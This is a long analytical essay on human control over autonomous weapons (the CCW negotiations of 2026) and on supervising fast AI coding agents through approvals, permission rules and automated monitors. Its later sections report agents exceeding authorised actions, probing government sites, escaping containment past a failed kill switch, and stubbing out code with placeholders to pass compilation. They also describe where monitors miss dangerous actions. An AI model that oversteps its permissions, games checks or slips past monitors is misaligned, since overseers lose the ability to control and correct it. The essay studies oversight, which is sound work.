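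A commander who studies the area, consults her lawyers and then launches a drone has exercised judgement before the launch, even if she cannot stop the drone afterwards. The word "appropriate" also lets the amount of judgement vary, which is sensible because a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs different supervision from a drone over a town. The drawback is that the organisation using the system decides how much judgement is enough, as with "reasonable" in ISO's technical standard on controllability.

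### Does existing law already require enough control?

All sides in Geneva accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. The law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

Russia thinks existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate found no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He called human control an important element of compliance but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, but offered the meeting no evidence. The United States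 also opposes a new binding instrument because it considers existing laws sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the September report only after stating that "control and human judgement" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It does not want the group's work to become the basis of a treaty. It also said the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

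The best argument on this side is that the law already forbids the most dangerous uses. Britain cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people planning an attack to judge its expected effects. The Red Cross wants new rules but agrees with much of this. Its delegate told the group that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. A commander who cannot foresee what a drone will do over a crowded city therefore has no right to launch it there, even without a new treaty.

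But countries have different duties under existing law. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated that the duties in the report, including legal reviews of new weapons, bind each state only to the extent of its own obligations. A separate treaty could give all its members the same duties.

Even countries with the same obligations can apply them differently. One army might conclude in good faith that the law allows a 100-square-kilometre search, and another that it allows only 10 square kilometres. Austria warned the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. It insisted that humans must always remain in control of these weapons and wanted a protocol to set out what is acceptable and what is not.

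Another argument for new rules is that some weapons should be banned even if an army could occasionally use them lawfully. The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an army could use such weapons without a significant risk of breaking the law, because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police would use them and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

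The Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons to attack an object only if it is military by nature, such as a tank, a warship or a military radar. The drone could therefore search for tanks but not for buses carrying soldiers. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

The case for a separate requirement is strongest where it adds something specific. A treaty that only told commanders to exercise human control would add little for countries that already have to foresee and limit the effects of every attack. An inspector could check compliance with a ban on targeting people, or with a rule limiting every mission's area, duration and number of engagements. The Red Cross describes its two proposals as additions to existing law, so supporters can't defend them merely as clarifications.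 They have to persuade governments to give up weapons that those governments believe they could use lawfully.

A uniform limit of fifty square kilometres, for example, might also be needlessly strict in the open ocean but reckless in a town. Negotiators could instead leave the figures out of the rules and require each commander to set and record limits for the mission. An investigator could then at least compare what the commander authorised with what the weapon did.

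### The November conference

The September report went to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of the membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. In the joint appeal *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

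The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

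The previous mandate, reproduced in a United Nations (2025) meeting report, required the group to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. The experts must now produce the instrument itself and take a position on its legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity to start negotiating at once.

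Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues, while Russia had asked for the group to remain a discussion forum. The outcome lies between these two positions. If the group keeps working by consensus, any party, including Russia or the United States, can still prevent it from recommending a binding protocol.

Supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Russia opposes moving the talks, and its delegate called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, so no single country could veto it. But neither Russia nor the United States joined that treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty made the same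 way would bind them only if they joined.

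## Can people supervise AI agents that work faster than anyone can read?

A commander who launches a tank-hunting drone sets its limits beforehand because nobody will approve each strike. Programmers have begun to supervise AI agents in much the same way. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by using tools, for example to run programs, edit files and send messages. If a bank asks an agent to fix a fault in its payment software, the agent might spend an hour searching the code, changing a dozen files, running the tests, reading the errors and trying again, choosing each step itself.

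Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a programming agent. The company has data that outsiders lack, but also a commercial interest in showing that agents need few interruptions.

### Why approving every step breaks down

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to make it ask before every action, but a developer may then face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, usually in the middle of other work. Each request also leaves out context the developer needs to judge the risk. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the agent created the folder ten minutes ago or the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. Because nearly all requests are harmless, people get used to approving them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", a form of automation complacency.

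Users accepted 93% of requests according to that account, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the loan clerk's confirmations, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they see the whole job at once. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

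Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

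The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The test did not measure how often people would catch a subtler danger, but they seem unlikely to do better.

Many users had already removed the safeguard themselves. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

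Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar change as people gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. They may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Neither figure measures whether they interrupted at the right moments.

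### Half a million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and discloses that he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and that he used an unreleased Claude model.

The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Over 11 eight-hour days, that comes to

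535,496 / (11 × 8 × 60) ≈ 101 lines a minute

The agents also worked through the night. About 64 of them ran at the busiest times, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. Someone reading ten lines a minute would need about 1,680 hours to read it all, or 42 weeks of full-time work.

Sumner supervised this more or less alone. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language. Claude wrote this up as a guide for the other agents, and Sumner read it. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

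For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the old and new code, and compared much of the code side by side himself.

Sumner also watched for signs that the process was going wrong, and when he found one he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, he wanted the agents to make the code compile, or translate into a program the computer could run, but some did this by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the agents had stopped using placeholders this way.

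Finally, Sumner relied on automated checks, which aren't affected by fatigue. The Rust compiler rejects several kinds of memory error that had caused problems in Bun for years. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and they made over a million checks on each operating system. Before accepting the new code, he confirmed that the tests were really running, because a skipped test doesn't report a failure. He put the code into the project's main copy but held back the official release.

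People later found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the finished program, so the feature worked in the developers' test version and broke for users. A person comparing the two versions could easily miss this. The reviewing agents may misread the code in the same way as the agents that wrote it, since they were also Claude.

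The outcome seems good so far. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026), an outside developer, found supporting evidence in his own copy, which contained an unreleased Bun version number. But there may be more faults than the 19 that people have noticed.

Sumner also had unusual advantages. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and he could have gone back to the old version any time before release. He had written the first version of Bun, so he understood the program and took responsibility for accepting the new one, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires. A bank that asked agents to write its first lending system would have no old version to compare it with, and perhaps nobody who knew how it should behave.

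### What a flat revert rate can show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the company merges it into the shared code.

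By April 2026, each developer was producing on average 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39% | 21% |
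| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in the same period a year later. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while the number with a human comment rose only from about 39 to 65.

Even so, the revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down by six points. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If the agents had filled the program with obvious faults, developers would have had to undo many more changes.

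But a fault counts towards the revert rate only if someone finds it and chooses to undo the change:

reverts = faulty changes merged × share that people notice × share that they undo instead of patching

If the share of faulty changes doubles while people notice half as large a proportion of them, the revert rate stays the same. People might well notice a smaller proportion when they have read less of the code. Some faults, such as security holes or designs that nobody can later understand well enough to change, also take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. When there are three times as many changes, a flat revert rate also means more reverts.

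More favourably, the result could mean that human reviewers never caught many faults, or that the AI reviewers catch about as many as people did. But the revert rate could also look the same if there were faults that nobody had found. The company could learn more by planting known faults in pull requests, as a bank can in payments.

The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers regard its productivity gain as an upper bound. Companies with older code or less enthusiasm for AI may produce fewer changes, so their reviewers may have a smaller backlog.

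### Supervising without reading everything

Permissions set beforehand take the least attention. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, but checks anything else that could do damage. Such limits work best when the computer enforces them. When Bun's tests kept exhausting the machine's resources, Sumner wrote that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", and he used the operating system to cap the tests' memory and processing power. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approving every step doesn't work, but wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has never had access to a bank's customer records can't leak them, even if it misreads its instructions.

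A supervisor can also require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude did the classifying and could see only part of what each agent was doing. At that rate, an agent that takes ten actions a minute would ask for approval once every 12 or 13 minutes. But a supervisor of 64 such agents would get about five requests a minute, which is too many to consider properly.

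An organisation can reduce that number by making more of the work reversible. Programmers keep a record of every change to a file, so they can restore yesterday's version in seconds. An agent at a bank could write letters to customers as drafts, and a clerk could read a sample before sending the whole batch. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, as the ten-minute hold did for payments.

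Automated monitors can watch the rest and alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor needs to track the whole sequence of steps, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. If a bank lets an agent refund up to £50 without asking, 200 refunds of £50 stay within the limit but cost the bank £10,000. An alert is useful only if the person can then see what the agent has done and take over. TS 8200 describes these abilities as observing a system's state and transferring control.

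### Stopping and restarting

If these measures fail, people need to be able to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it. The model did unwanted things that earlier tests had not revealed, partly because it kept trying where previous models would have given up.

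OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The user can then inspect the work and stop it or let it continue. When OpenAI repeated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

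OpenAI published no catch rate, and its own staff judged the severity. The case still shows what made the model easier to withdraw: few people had access, somebody was watching, and no customer depended on it. OpenAI could also have stopped a product with millions of users, but that would have been much harder.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta went beyond what people had authorised. Several of that year's pauses in training followed such incidents. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models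 after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its restrictions on internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The shutdown work may have been overdue, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the "kill switch" had failed in the September incident.

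Anthropic announced a different kind of pause on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped releasing new advanced models to the public and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Smaller research projects will continue during the pause, which Anthropic may extend in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

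The pauses of 2026 show that AI developers, unlike the officials behind Robodebt, are sometimes willing to stop, even when they lose a lot by doing so. The pauses are weaker evidence that developers can stop an agent in time, as Knight Capital's staff could not do with their router, because most came after the agents had acted. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

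### Does a monitor keep people in control?

One answer is that people keep control by deciding which actions are off limits, while an automated monitor applies that decision to thousands of actions that no one could read. The SEC expected Knight to have an automatic limit on its orders for the same reason. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked six or seven times as many dangerous commands as people did, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. People also keep the decisions they are better placed to make. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

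The other answer is that people who used to rely too much on the agent now rely too much on the monitor. It rarely interrupts them, so they have little reason to wonder what it misses. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the monitor on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the monitor missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as permitted by the user.

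People are unlikely to catch what a monitor like this lets through. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed in the experiment with paid testers, the testers had refused only six. Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Sending people more alerts wouldn't necessarily help. The earlier version also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the monitor would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 400. Someone who reviewed every block would see about 50 false alarms for each real danger, and would probably start approving blocked actions out of habit. Auto mode avoids this by telling the agent to find another way, but then the user doesn't hear about most blocks.

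Users also give up some control to the supplier. Anthropic wrote the monitor's basic rules and made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Users can change what the monitor blocks and which places it trusts, but a user who has never looked at these settings resembles the bank's head of fraud, who accepted responsibility for software she didn't understand.

Both answers are partly right, and which one applies depends mostly on whether anyone checks the monitor. People can test a monitor at their own pace, however fast the agent works. An organisation could run it on 1,000 planted errors overnight, whereas a clerk would need weeks to review that many. It should also have outsiders look for errors that its own staff haven't imagined. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations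 that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Even a well-tested monitor shouldn't be the only protection against a mistake that nobody can undo. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who reviews a few such changes a week can spend an hour on each, and won't have just approved 50 harmless requests.
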